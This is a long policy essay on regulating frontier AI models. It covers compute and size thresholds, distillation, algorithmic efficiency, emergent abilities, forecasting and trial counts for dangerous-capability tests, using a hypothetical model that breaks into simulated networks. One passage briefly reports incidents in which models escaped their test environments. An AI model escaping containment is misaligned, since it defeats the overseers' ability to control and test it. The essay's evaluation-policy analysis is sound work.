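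Being covered by a law doesn't make a company safe either. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that no existing law or proposal requires a developer's safety practices to adequately address the risks. ARI is an advocacy group that was about to publish its own proposal, and Senator Schiff has since proposed requiring approval before release. But ARI's criticism still applies to the state laws, which mainly require companies to publish their plans and report incidents. To enforce a stricter duty, a regulator would need a way to judge whether a company's safeguards were good enough for its models.

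### How much a limited claim is worth

That judgement would have to draw partly on tests, and supporters of attestation can argue that the other alternatives would too. Developers would need tests to support parts of a safety case, and Ball and Ramakrishnan want them to disclose which tests they have run. Barnett and Thiergart recommend cautious "red lines" that would halt development when a model showed certain abilities in tests, and say they have no adequate replacement for today's reliance on evaluations.

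Supporters can also argue that attestations are deliberately limited claims. If the success rate under the same conditions rose from 6% for Model Q to 15% for its next version, the increase would be a useful warning even if both figures understated the models' capabilities. Without a fixed set of tasks, the regulator might not notice the change.

The defence is weaker when officials use a low score to clear a model. Levy and Perl acknowledge that a badly chosen range of test conditions could lead to certifying the wrong thing. They suggest adding a monitor that detects when a car has left the certified conditions and switches it to a low-risk manoeuvre. That may work for severe weather, which sensors can detect. Detecting the change is much harder with a chatbot, because a request for help with an attack can look like ordinary programming work.

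A regulator could therefore treat high and low results differently. A high success rate in a realistic test is good evidence of danger, and would justify extra safeguards at once. If the rate is low, the regulator could waive some measures against the tested ability, such as stricter filters on hacking requests. It should still require the developer to protect the parameters against theft and report serious incidents, because those duties also guard against abilities that the testers missed.

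## Whether compute and size still predict capability

A compute threshold works as a filter only if dangerous general-purpose models are above it. Critics therefore need only show that models below the threshold can do what models above it can, or soon will, even if compute is still useful.

Compute predicts capability well among models trained at the same time by the same method, but it can predict badly when the time and method differ. If a company trains two models in the same month by the same method and gives one ten times the compute, that one will almost certainly be better. A legal compute threshold relies on a harder comparison, because it is set in one year and applied to models that other companies train years later by other methods.

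### Why size is the weaker measure

Parameter counts are an even rougher guide to capability than compute, though the EU's Annex XIII still lists them among its criteria for designating a model. One reason is that extra parameters help only if the model has enough data to learn from, as Gupta, Walker and colleagues (2024) argue in *Data-Centric AI Governance*. Their main example is image segmentation, in which a model outlines the objects in a picture. UniLSeg, with 170 million parameters, scored 81.7 out of 100 on a standard test, while Google's PaliGemma, with 3 billion, scored 73.4. This is good evidence that capable narrow models can fall under a size limit, but weaker evidence about general-purpose models, because UniLSeg is a specialist and PaliGemma is a broader model that handles both pictures and text.

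Many recent models are also sparse, meaning each token passes through only some of the parameters. DeepSeek's V3, on which the company built R1, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the rule of thumb gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. A model that used all 671 billion parameters for every token would have needed about 6 × 10^25. Both models would fall on the same side of any size limit, though the second would have taken about 18 times as much compute to train.

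Distillation further weakens the link between a model's size or compute and its capability, because a small model can learn from a large one's outputs. Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* relays a report from the research firm SemiAnalysis that Anthropic finished training its large Claude 3.5 Opus but, instead of releasing it, used it to write training data for the mid-sized Claude 3.5 Sonnet and to help grade Sonnet's answers. If so, Opus's training contributed to Sonnet's capability, but neither Sonnet's size nor its own training compute would reflect that.

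Companies rarely publish the sizes of their closed models, and prices are an unreliable guide to them. Larger models cost more to run, but a price also depends on the company's profit margin, its chips and how efficiently it uses them, so a price cut doesn't mean that a model has shrunk.

### Smaller training runs with higher scores

Each GPT generation before GPT-5 was roughly 100 times larger than the one before it, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* On that trend, GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 operations for pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used less pretraining compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, which had come out six months earlier.

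IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports that on 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, compared models' pretraining loss with their scores on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better, and the index combines many benchmarks. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have losses between 0.902 and 0.904 but score 127, 142.5 and 149. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss, 0.876, but scores only 137.

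The 22-point difference between GPT-4o and o3 on Epoch AI's index comes from what happens after pretraining. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to teach o1 and o3 to work through problems at length. The best score on the index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so the difference equals about a year and a half of progress. Kaplan found the same pattern in his own company's models. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have nearly identical pretraining losses but score 130, 133 and 140.

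| Smaller or less heavily pretrained model | Model it beat | What is known about size or training | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniLSeg | PaliGemma | 170 million parameters against 3 billion | 81.7 against 73.4, image segmentation |
| o3 | GPT-4.5 | Pretraining loss of 0.902 against 0.876 | 149 against 137, Anthropic's version of the index |
| GPT-5 | GPT-4.5 | Less pretraining compute, by Epoch AI's estimate | 150 on Epoch AI's index against 137 on Anthropic's version |
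| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-4.5 | Under 10^26 operations, according to Anthropic; OpenAI has not published GPT-4.5's total | 140 against 137, Anthropic's version of the index |

The GPT-5 row mixes two versions of the index, but they give similar scores. For example, o1 scores 142.3 on Epoch AI's version and 142.5 on Anthropic's.

A single score can also hide differences between skills. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer he believed OpenAI had considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet. Yet GPT-4.5 scores four points higher on the overall index.

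The figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet comes from Anthropic, which told the business professor Ethan Mollick that the model was not a 10^26-operation model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train (quoted in Willison, 2025). California's 2025 policy report gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1 as examples of frontier models. If Anthropic's account is right, the law that Governor Newsom signed that September would not have covered Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It almost certainly would not have covered R1 either, since training V3, the model R1 is built on, took only about a thirtieth of the law's compute threshold.

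These comparisons are limited because pretraining loss is not the same as pretraining compute, and the compute totals in the Californian and European laws also include reinforcement learning. If OpenAI used a great deal of compute for o3's later training, a count under those laws would include some of what the loss figures miss. OpenAI hasn't published how much it used.

### How fast the required compute falls

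Developers need less compute each year to reach the same ability, because they find better model designs, training data and methods. Estimates of the rate differ widely. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) uses an estimate that the compute needed for a given result falls by a factor of 2.8 each year, which means it halves every eight months. The estimate comes from Ho and colleagues, who compared how well language models from different years predicted text.

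Another method uses benchmark scores to place models from different years on one scale of capability, then compares how much compute it took to train them. It suggests that the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of about six each year. The range is 1 to 50, and a factor of 1 would mean no improvement.

The highest of these estimates, 16 to 60 times a year, comes from a forum post, *catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*. The post groups models by capability score and tracks how the compute of the most efficient models in each group falls over time. Its author says in the comments that the results span a very wide range and change a lot with choices that shouldn't matter much. In one group, leaving out xAI's Grok 3 gave an estimate of 3.5 orders of magnitude a year, or more than 3,000 times.

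The methods measure somewhat different things. A model's ability to predict text comes mostly from pretraining, so an estimate based on it misses improvements from later training. The forum post measures catching up, which is easier than reaching an ability first because followers can copy published methods and train on the leader's outputs. Catching up is more relevant to a fixed threshold, since the danger is that someone later reaches the same ability with a smaller training run. But developers may tune small models to do well on popular benchmarks, which would make the compute needed for a given ability appear to fall faster than it does.

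If an ability needs 10^26 operations today, the number of years until it needs only 10^25 is log 10 divided by the log of the yearly improvement factor.

| Yearly fall in required compute | Time until the ability needs 10^25 operations | Operations needed after three years |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 2.1 years | 3.7 × 10^24 |
| 6 times | 1.3 years | 4.6 × 10^23 |
| 16 times | 0.8 years | 2.4 × 10^22 |
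| 60 times | 0.6 years | 4.6 × 10^20 |

The last row's rate of 60 times a year is hard to believe. Transformer describes 10^27 operations as a million times GPT-2's training run, which puts GPT-2, a 2019 model, at about 10^21. If the compute needed to match a model fell 60-fold each year, anyone could match a 10^26-operation model three years later with about half of GPT-2's compute. A rate that high might hold for a few months while followers copy a new method, but probably not for years.

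Even the slowest of these rates is a problem for the laws. More than three years have passed since President Biden's order introduced the 10^26 threshold. If the required compute fell threefold a year, an ability that needed 10^26 operations at the time would need about 3 × 10^24 now, which is also below the European threshold.

Some of the evidence that critics cite on whether compute still predicts capability concerns the compute needed to run a model, not to train it. Gupta and colleagues describe image classifiers whose accuracy rose from 81.8% to 84.4% in less than a year while the operations they needed fell by 42%, from 17.6 billion to 10.2 billion. Numbers that small can only be the operations for processing one image, so they don't show that training the classifiers took less compute.

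### Computing that the total leaves out

Users can make up for a smaller training run by using more computing on each answer, for example by asking for a hundred answers and keeping the best. Gundlach and colleagues discuss the assumption that doubling the computing per answer makes up for halving the training compute. On that assumption, a model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations could match a 10^26-operation model by using five times as much computing on each answer. A model that is harmless when a user spends a dollar on a task could then be dangerous when a user spends a thousand.

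In *Is AI progress slowing down?*, Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor expected at the end of 2024 that the gains from using more compute per answer would be unpredictable and would vary between fields. A regulator therefore can't account for these gains by multiplying every model's training compute total by the same number. Better tools and prompts add to the uncertainty.

The laws deal better with fine-tuning than with distillation. California's compute total includes later training, so a company that fine-tunes a large existing model must count the original training as well as its own. With distillation, the count starts from zero because the student is a new model. If the teacher took 3 × 10^26 operations to train and the student took 5 × 10^24, the student is below both the American and the European thresholds, however much it learned from the teacher.

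Regulators would also have trouble noticing if a developer avoided a threshold through distillation, fine-tuning or splitting up its training. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) finds that governments rely on compute figures that developers report themselves, and that none of the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom has set up an independent technical way to check for this kind of avoidance.

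### A $1,000 model against the frontier

Gundlach and colleagues use the efficiency figures to ask whether developers with little money will catch up. They compare a leading company, whose spending on its largest training run grows about 3.6-fold a year, with a developer who never spends more than $1,000. Both begin with 10^20 operations. Each year a dollar buys 1.4 times as many operations, and better methods make each operation worth 2.8 times as much. A scaling law then gives each model's loss:

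loss = 1.7 + 1070 × C^(−0.155)

Here C is effective compute, meaning operations adjusted for better methods, and 1.7 is the part of the loss that no amount of compute can remove. The small developer's effective compute grows about 3.9-fold a year and the company's about 14-fold. After t years, the gap between their losses is:

gap = 0.85 × (3.9^(−0.155t) − 14^(−0.155t))

The gap in how well the company's and the small developer's models predict text starts at zero, peaks at about 0.20 after 3.3 years and falls to about 0.09 after ten. It falls even though the company is by then using about 10^27 operations for a run, ten times the American threshold, and the small developer only about 3 × 10^21, more than 30,000 times below it.

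The date of the peak depends heavily on the exponent. Using the exponent of 0.057 from an older scaling law, Gundlach and colleagues put the peak at about ten years. They also assume that everyone gets better methods at the same time, but a company can keep a discovery secret, which makes its lead last longer.

Small differences in loss may also matter more for dangerous tasks than for ordinary ones. A model that gets each step of a 20-step cyberattack right 95% of the time, and can't correct its mistakes, succeeds in about 36% of attempts. If it gets each step right 90% of the time, it succeeds in about 12%. Gundlach and colleagues likewise find that the leading company keeps its advantage longer on tasks with several steps.

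Their real-world evidence is mixed. On a benchmark of academic knowledge, the best model priced between $0.50 and $1 per million tokens came much closer over time to the best model at any price. But when they compared models by parameter count instead of price, the gap appeared constant or growing, and they called the data inconclusive. The theory assumes that every model learns to predict the same body of human text. They are unsure whether it holds for reinforcement learning and for training on text that models write themselves, which have become important sources of progress.

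The predicted convergence between small developers and the frontier is therefore unproven. But a fixed threshold can fail under a much weaker assumption, which is that small developers will reach the capability level that was dangerous when the legislature set the threshold, even if they never approach the frontier.

### What Anthropic reportedly said about its own models

The most direct evidence about recent models comes from two Anthropic statements that are available only through news reports. *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, a report by the Chinese technology news site IT之家, covers a statement by co-founder Sam McCandlish on 4 December 2026. He said that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier, and that some took far fewer. The site's report on Kaplan gives the same figure. Neither report gives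 a total for any individual model.

The claim is plausible, since Anthropic had already said much the same about Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 2025. McCandlish acknowledged that the disclosure would help competitors, but Anthropic could also gain from it, because a reputation for training good models cheaply appeals to investors. Outsiders would need the company's records to check the figure.

If it is right, California's law covers less of Anthropic's work than the law's drafters probably expected. A company becomes a frontier developer by training, or starting to train, a single model above the threshold, as La Nación's *Artificial Intelligence Act* explains. It must publish a transparency report when it releases or changes a frontier model. Anthropic could therefore be a frontier developer without having to publish a report for most of the models it released in 2026.

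McCandlish said that since June Anthropic had recommended a threshold of 10^25 operations for models from large developers. He thought this might affect Anthropic more than most other companies because he believes it trains more efficiently. Anthropic had already asked for broader compute coverage in future when it endorsed the California bill in September 2025, according to La Nación's *Respaldada por Anthropic*. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #173* confirms that the company published policy proposals in June 2026.

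According to IT之家, McCandlish also said that reliance on the 10^26 threshold had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. This claim has no independent support yet. Governor Newsom released recommendations for stronger safety laws on 18 November, after a series of incidents in which models escaped their test environments. Random Lengths News' account of them, *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), covers independent testing and emergency shutdowns but doesn't mention a compute threshold.

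### Where more compute still means a better model

Extra compute can still improve a model's capability. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) found that a simple power law for the logarithm of accuracy could predict results on several popular benchmarks from the training budget. The study kept the ratio of training tokens to parameters fixed, so its finding applies to a developer that enlarges a model without changing its recipe. A regulator can't use it to rank models from companies with different recipes.

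Comparisons within one company support the same conclusion. GPT-4.5 scored lower than OpenAI's reasoning models but ten points higher than GPT-4o, which was also not a reasoning model. Anthropic's Mythos is a more recent example. The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026) quotes leaked drafts in which Anthropic described Mythos as larger than its Opus models and reported "dramatically higher scores" in coding, academic reasoning and cybersecurity. The drafts were marketing material, and greater size may not have been the only reason for the gain. Still, Anthropic would have had little reason to build a model it described as very expensive to run if it expected no benefit from greater size.

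OpenAI has also reported renewed progress in pretraining. In November 2026 its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published its models' log-perplexity, a measure of pretraining loss, on a fixed sample of the company's own code. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* gives values of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. At about 0.76, OpenAI's models began regularly solving mathematics problems that had long been open. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the values barely changed from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, apart from GPT-4.5, and then fell steeply from GPT-5.3 onwards.

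Pretraining contributed little to OpenAI's progress for almost three years and now seems to matter again. The loss figures don't show how much of the recent improvement came from more compute and how much from better methods. An employee of METR, speaking personally, preferred perplexity to compute because efficiency gains appear to be a large part of progress and a compute count misses them.

Pachocki wants companies to agree on a limit, based on measures such as log-perplexity, that they would pass only after meeting safety conditions. This would solve part of the problem with compute thresholds, since a developer that found a more efficient method would reach the limit with less compute. Kaplan objected that reinforcement learning can make a model much more capable without changing its pretraining loss. By his figures, a limit on loss would have restricted GPT-4.5 before the more capable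 o3. Results are also difficult to compare across companies. Microsoft could report 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base only because it had OpenAI's private test data and divides text into tokens the same way OpenAI does.

The best score on Epoch AI's index has risen fairly steadily since 2024, which makes the next year's frontier easier to forecast. This trend supports compute as a predictor of capability less than it might seem to, because it continued through the release of GPT-5, for which OpenAI used less pretraining compute than before. GPT-5's release date would have predicted its score better than the size of its pretraining run.

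### A lower threshold that follows the developer

A compute threshold can still identify companies that deserve attention. Companies that can afford very large training runs also have the chips and staff to improve models in other ways, and they can distil their largest models into smaller ones. A law could use one large run to identify the developer and then require tests of all its leading models, regardless of how much compute each one used. That would cover a distilled model or a Claude model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations.

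Being below the compute threshold is a poor reason to treat a model as safe. Anthropic's proposed threshold of 10^25 would cover more models now, but that advantage would last only about two years if the compute needed for a given capability fell threefold a year, and about ten months if it fell sixteenfold. Officials would have to keep lowering the threshold to cover the same capabilities, which is the opposite of what Erben and colleagues recommend for Europe and what the July text of the FRONTIER Act would allow.

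A company that had never trained a large model would still escape testing. Training DeepSeek's V3 used about a third of the compute needed to reach even the European threshold, not counting the reinforcement learning that later produced R1. To catch a similar model, a regulator would need a reason other than compute to test it, such as a high benchmark score or a sudden rise in use.

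## Whether capabilities arrive abruptly

A regulator can use benchmark scores as a warning only if they rise before a model becomes dangerous. Suppose Model Q breaks into 6% of simulated networks, and its successors break into 7% and then 9%. The regulator can see scores approaching the 8% limit and prepare. But if three models in a row score close to zero and the fourth scores 40%, even precise measurements of the first three give no warning. Long gaps between tests make this worse. If an assessor tests a system every six months and a dangerous ability appears one month after a test, the developer can rely on an outdated result for another five months.

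### Abilities that smaller models lacked

The dispute over sudden abilities goes back to *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022), which called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. On a graph of performance against training compute, such an ability appears as a flat line at the level of random guessing, followed by a steep rise that nobody could predict by extending the flat part.

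One of their examples is MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. Models trained with about 10^22 operations or fewer did no better than guessing, while models trained with 3 to 5 × 10^23 did much better. Another is a test of whether models understand words in context. GPT-3 failed it, and its developers suspected that the model's design was the cause. Google's PaLM later passed with about 2.5 × 10^24 operations and no major change of design, so GPT-3's developers were wrong to suspect the design when scores did not improve with scale.

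The jumps may look sharper than they were because Wei and colleagues had few models to compare. The PaLM version that passed used roughly eight times as much compute as the next smaller one, equivalent to about a year and a half of growth at the fourfold annual rate. Versions in between might have shown a gradual rise.

The amount of compute at which an ability appears isn't fixed either. On 14 tasks, a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat random guessing while two larger models that had used more training compute did not.

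### How scoring can create a jump

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied that researchers often create the jump through their choice of score. Suppose a task has ten steps and a model gets credit only if it completes all of them. If the model completes each step with probability p, independently of the others, it completes the whole task with probability p^10.

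| Accuracy on each step | Average number of correct steps out of ten | Chance of ten correct steps in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.001 |
| 0.8 | 8 | 0.11 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 9.5 | 0.60 |
| 0.99 | 9.9 | 0.90 |

A model that gets half the steps right gets almost the same all-or-nothing score as one that gets none right. In a test of 200 such tasks, it has an 82% chance of completing none. The score rises sharply as accuracy on each step goes from 0.8 to 0.95, although the model is improving steadily.

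Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation on GPT-3 models doing arithmetic. Accuracy on longer sums jumped suddenly as models got larger when every digit had to be right, but performance improved smoothly when they counted the wrong digits in the same answers. On a larger set of sums, even the smallest models got some completely right, more often than chance would explain. In BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 benchmarks, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring methods, both all-or-nothing.

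Wei and colleagues had already warned that a score without partial credit could hide gradual progress. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that models were assigning higher probability to the right answers while accuracy was still flat. But they couldn't predict from this when accuracy would start to rise.

The danger can still rise abruptly even when a better score rises gradually. An attacker may need every step of a break-in to work, and in that case the all-or-nothing score measures the harm. With ten steps, a model that gets each one right 70% of the time succeeds in about 3% of attacks, well below Model Q's 8% limit. At 80% per step, it succeeds in about 11%, which exceeds the limit. Snell, Wallace and colleagues similarly point out in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024) that the measure policymakers care about may itself be discontinuous.

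An assessor can still get earlier warning by scoring the steps separately. If accuracy per step rose from 60% to 70% between two models, complete attacks would still be rare, but one more improvement of that size would take the next model over the limit.

This works less well if the steps differ greatly in difficulty. Suppose a model gets each of nine steps right 99% of the time but can never do the tenth, finding an unknown security flaw. Its average accuracy is 89%, from which the formula predicts success in about 32% of attacks, though the true figure is zero. If its successor can do the tenth step half the time, the true figure rises to about 46%. Whether dangerous abilities arrive suddenly therefore depends partly on whether models learn individual skills suddenly.

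### Jumps that remain under gradual scores

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, found that some skills start late even when measured with a gradual score. They trained more than 30 models, ranging from 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. On 12 sets of tasks, models with the same pretraining loss got about the same results, whatever their size.

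On eight sets of tasks, results improved steadily as the loss fell. On the other four, which were exam questions and mathematics problems in each language, models did no better than chance until the loss reached about 2.2. That number depends on their training text, so it isn't comparable with the losses that OpenAI and Anthropic have published. For the exam questions, Du and colleagues also measured the probability that models gave to the right answer, which could have risen gradually from the start but stayed flat until about the same loss. Another gradual measure, which Schaeffer and colleagues had used, improved earlier, but Du and colleagues doubt that this always reflects better performance.

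Results climbed gradually after the loss fell below 2.2. These skills therefore appeared late and then improved steadily, and a regulator who tested often enough could have seen them developing. OpenAI observed that its models began regularly solving open mathematics problems at a certain loss, which may be a similar pattern.

Chance also affects which skills a model learns. Training begins with random parameter values, which depend on a number called the seed. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models of various sizes to add numbers of up to 35 digits, using 200 seeds for each size, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the models split into a group that did well and a group that did badly. The split remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced their all-or-nothing score with a gradual one.

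The share of successful models mostly rose gradually with size. But a researcher who trained only one model at each size could see either a jump or a smooth improvement, depending on the random seeds. Highly successful models first appeared when the networks had three layers, so there was also a real threshold.

For a more realistic test, Zhao and colleagues took Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, replaced some of the final parameters with random values and trained 80 copies of each model further. Exam questions made up a tenth of the new training data. Some copies of the 0.5-billion-parameter model almost never gave a valid multiple-choice answer, and the rest scored at least the 25% expected from guessing. Copies of the 1.5-billion-parameter model all scored around that level or higher.

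Much of this difference was in whether a copy had learned the answer format, so the experiment is weak evidence about dangerous abilities. But it does show that using loss as a warning sign can miss such differences. The copies' overall training losses formed a single smooth cluster, so a regulator looking only at loss could not have seen that the copies fell into two groups.

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports jumps within single training runs. The study covered models with 14 million to 410 million parameters, using ten seeds for each size. One task was to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. Every model with at least 160 million parameters learned to do this, though at different points in training, and some of the smaller models never did. Over a run of 143,000 steps, the probability of the right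 answer typically jumped between two saved versions of a model that were 1,000 steps apart.

The jump came when the model learned which earlier parts of the text to use. Baherwani and colleagues took up to 16 of the attention patterns that determine this from the version after the jump and copied them into the version before it. The earlier version could then do most of what the later one could, so the abrupt change was in the model itself. An assessor who tested the earlier version would have cleared a model that learned the skill in the next 1% of its training.

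All these models are tiny by today's standards, and nobody can afford to train a frontier model from 200 seeds. Larger models also learned more reliably in both studies, so luck may matter less for skills that frontier models already have. But Zhao and colleagues found the split at sizes where models were just becoming able to learn a skill, and frontier models could be at that size for a new dangerous ability. Two companies might then use the same recipe and get models with different abilities. An attestation for one model wouldn't be valid for the other, or for a second model the same company trained with that recipe.

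### How far ahead researchers can predict

Developers use small models to predict how large ones will perform because large ones are expensive to train. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study to check how often this should work. Performance followed a simple trend as pretraining loss fell on only 18 of them (39%). On the rest, it got worse, changed direction, varied too much, showed no trend or rose suddenly. Sudden rises were only one of these patterns, so the result doesn't mean that 61% of abilities arrive abruptly.

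The earlier study, *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (2024), found that average performance over many tasks was predictable. Both findings can be true, because irregularities on single tasks can cancel out in an average. For the same reason, the steady rise of Epoch AI's capability index doesn't mean that each ability is rising steadily. A regulator worried about bioweapons needs a forecast for one particular ability.

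Small changes to a test can also alter the trend. Lourie and colleagues compared two research groups' results on a set of everyday reasoning questions. One group's results followed a clean trend, while the other's changed direction as models improved. The groups' models differed in design, and their tests offered different numbers of answer choices. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), which reviews this research, concludes that better scoring removes some of the irregularity but not all of it.

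Snell and colleagues tried something harder, which was to predict when models would learn a task that all the available ones still failed. They noticed that fine-tuning on a task lets weaker models start to do it, and that more fine-tuning data lets even weaker ones start. They described performance this way:

score = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

Here L is the model's pretraining loss, B is the score from guessing, E is the loss at which the model starts to improve, and A sets how fast it improves after that. Snell and colleagues fine-tuned saved versions of a 3-billion-parameter model on different amounts of data and measured how E changed. They then extrapolated to a model given only a few examples in its prompt, and checked the prediction against models with 7 and 13 billion parameters that could already do the tasks. The predicted E was within 0.1 of the true value on all four tasks. The table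 shows how much less compute they could use for the models behind a prediction and still get it right, and the equivalent time if compute grows fourfold each year.

| Task | Successful prediction ahead, in training compute | Equivalent time |
|---|---|---|
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 4.3 times | 13 months |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 3.9 times | 12 months |
| Judging whether sentences are grammatical (CoLA) | 2.3 times | 7 months |
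| Everyday reasoning (CommonsenseQA) | 1.9 times | 6 months |

The actual warning time would be shorter, since better training methods also make abilities appear earlier. Snell and colleagues report that, for tasks small models can already partly do, OpenAI predicted the performance of models trained with 1,000 times more compute. Snell and colleagues themselves predicted that Meta's LLaMA 2 would start solving a set of difficult programming problems at around 325 billion parameters, but Meta's largest version had 70 billion, so they couldn't test this prediction.

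Their method is promising for predicting dangerous abilities because it can give a warning while a model still fails the test. But an evaluator would need training examples of the dangerous task, and the fine-tuned models would need protection. Snell and colleagues also expect fine-tuning to be less informative about agents, which must combine many skills.

Looking inside a model for a simpler skill that normally comes first can also give warning of a new capability. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, trained 30 small models that differed only in their random seeds and tracked an internal component that attends to the previous word. The time it formed predicted almost perfectly the order in which the models learned to continue repeated patterns. The median lead time was about 15% of the training run.

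Howe then built an artificial language in which the component was useful for other reasons, and stopped ten models from learning the main skill. The component still formed in all ten, so the warning was false every time, but a stricter rule that also used other signs gave no false alarms. The study is a single-author preprint about small models and a skill whose mechanism researchers already understood. Nobody has a comparable list of internal signs for the ability to plan a cyberattack.

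### Sudden gains from new training methods

Much of this research concerns pretraining, but reinforcement learning can also produce sudden gains. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) gave a 4-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3 a family of puzzles in an invented programming language. The model solved none of the test puzzles, even with 128 attempts at each. Ordinary reinforcement learning didn't help, because it rewarded only complete solutions and the model never found one.

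Sun and colleagues then gave the model partial credit for about 100 steps, before going back to rewarding only complete solutions. For roughly 450 more steps, it succeeded less than 1% of the time. Then its success rate rose abruptly, and by the end of training it could solve every test puzzle within 128 attempts.

All-or-nothing scoring may explain some of this jump. But partial-credit scores predicted the jump poorly, since they had levelled off while complete solutions were still extremely rare. The gain did not require a larger model, and it appeared only with the right training recipe. An outsider who knew the model's size and had tested it before this training would have had little reason to expect the gain.

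Researchers dispute how often this happens in larger models. Sun and colleagues cite others who think reinforcement learning mostly makes a model more reliable at what it can already do occasionally. If they are right, evaluators could get a warning by allowing many attempts and looking for a rare success. In Sun and colleagues' own experiments, the trained models did well on harder versions of familiar problems but much worse on problems that needed a completely different approach.

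Forecasts for recent models also did worse when training methods changed. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tested several ways of predicting a new model's capability from earlier models. Failures in early 2025 coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which judges from before then underestimated. Errors grew with the new model's lead over the strongest earlier model, except with a method that compared models in pairs.

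Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, had more success with a less ambitious forecast. Using about 7,000 versions of models from 2022 to 2026, they estimated the highest scores developers could normally reach with a given amount of pretraining compute. They fitted these ceilings to older models and checked them on newer ones. On four of six benchmarks, the share of newer models below the ceiling was within two percentage points of the expected share. But the ceiling for mathematical reasoning kept rising, so a regulator who used the old one would have underestimated newer models.

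Progress can be smooth across the industry while one company's models differ greatly. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts models on a common scale and estimates that the best ones improve by 0.55 units a year. GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 differ by about that much, though OpenAI released them only six months apart. The study also extrapolates the trend but warns that this simple forecast may be wrong.

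### A forecast needs its own record

Model Q's 95% interval, from 3% to 10%, describes the version that the assessor tested. It doesn't mean that the next version has a 95% chance of falling in the same range, because that version might have a new skill, a different training method or a different random seed. Testing Model Q on more tasks would narrow the interval but wouldn't make it a better forecast of the next version's results.

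A regulator who wants to know about the next version needs a separate forecast and a way to judge how reliable such forecasts are. A forecaster could file a 90% interval for each new model before anyone tested it, and the assessor could later record whether the result fell inside. About 18 of every 20 intervals should contain the result. If only 12 did, the regulator would have good reason to think the intervals were too narrow. The record should cover each dangerous ability separately, since a forecaster who predicts general benchmark results well may predict cyberattack ability badly.

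Even if past forecasts were accurate, many new ones could be wrong at once when developers adopt a new training method. The safest use of a forecast is therefore to decide when to prepare harder tests and stronger safeguards. Developers would still have to test for dangerous abilities during training, especially after a stage of reinforcement learning, and test the finished model before release, even if the forecast was reassuring.

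## How many trials a capability range needs

Model Q broke into 12 of 200 simulated networks, which put its success rate between 3% and 10%. More attempts would narrow that range, and an assessor can work out before testing roughly how many are needed. The number depends mostly on how low a rate the regulator wants to rule out. If every attempt fails, 14 are enough to rule out a success rate of 20%, but ruling out 0.01% takes about 30,000.

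### When the model never succeeds

The simplest case is a system that fails every time. If its true success rate is p and the attempts are independent, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance exactly 5%:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n

If a system fails 100 trials in a row, the upper bound on its success rate is about 3%. Its true rate might be zero or it might be 2%, because a system that succeeds 2% of the time still has a 13% chance of failing all 100.

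| Success rate to rule out | Failures in a row needed |
|---|---|
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

Making 29,956 attempts is practical if each is a single question that a computer can mark in a second. If each attempt lasts eight hours, the time limit in Model Q's test, a hundred copies of the model running side by side would need about 100 days.

Requiring zero successes also causes false alarms. A system with a true success rate of 0.1% is well under a 1% limit, yet has a 26% chance of succeeding at least once in 299 attempts. An assessor can avoid most of these false alarms by planning a longer test that allows one or two successes.

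| Successes allowed | Attempts needed to rule out 1% | Chance that a system with a true rate of 0.1% passes |
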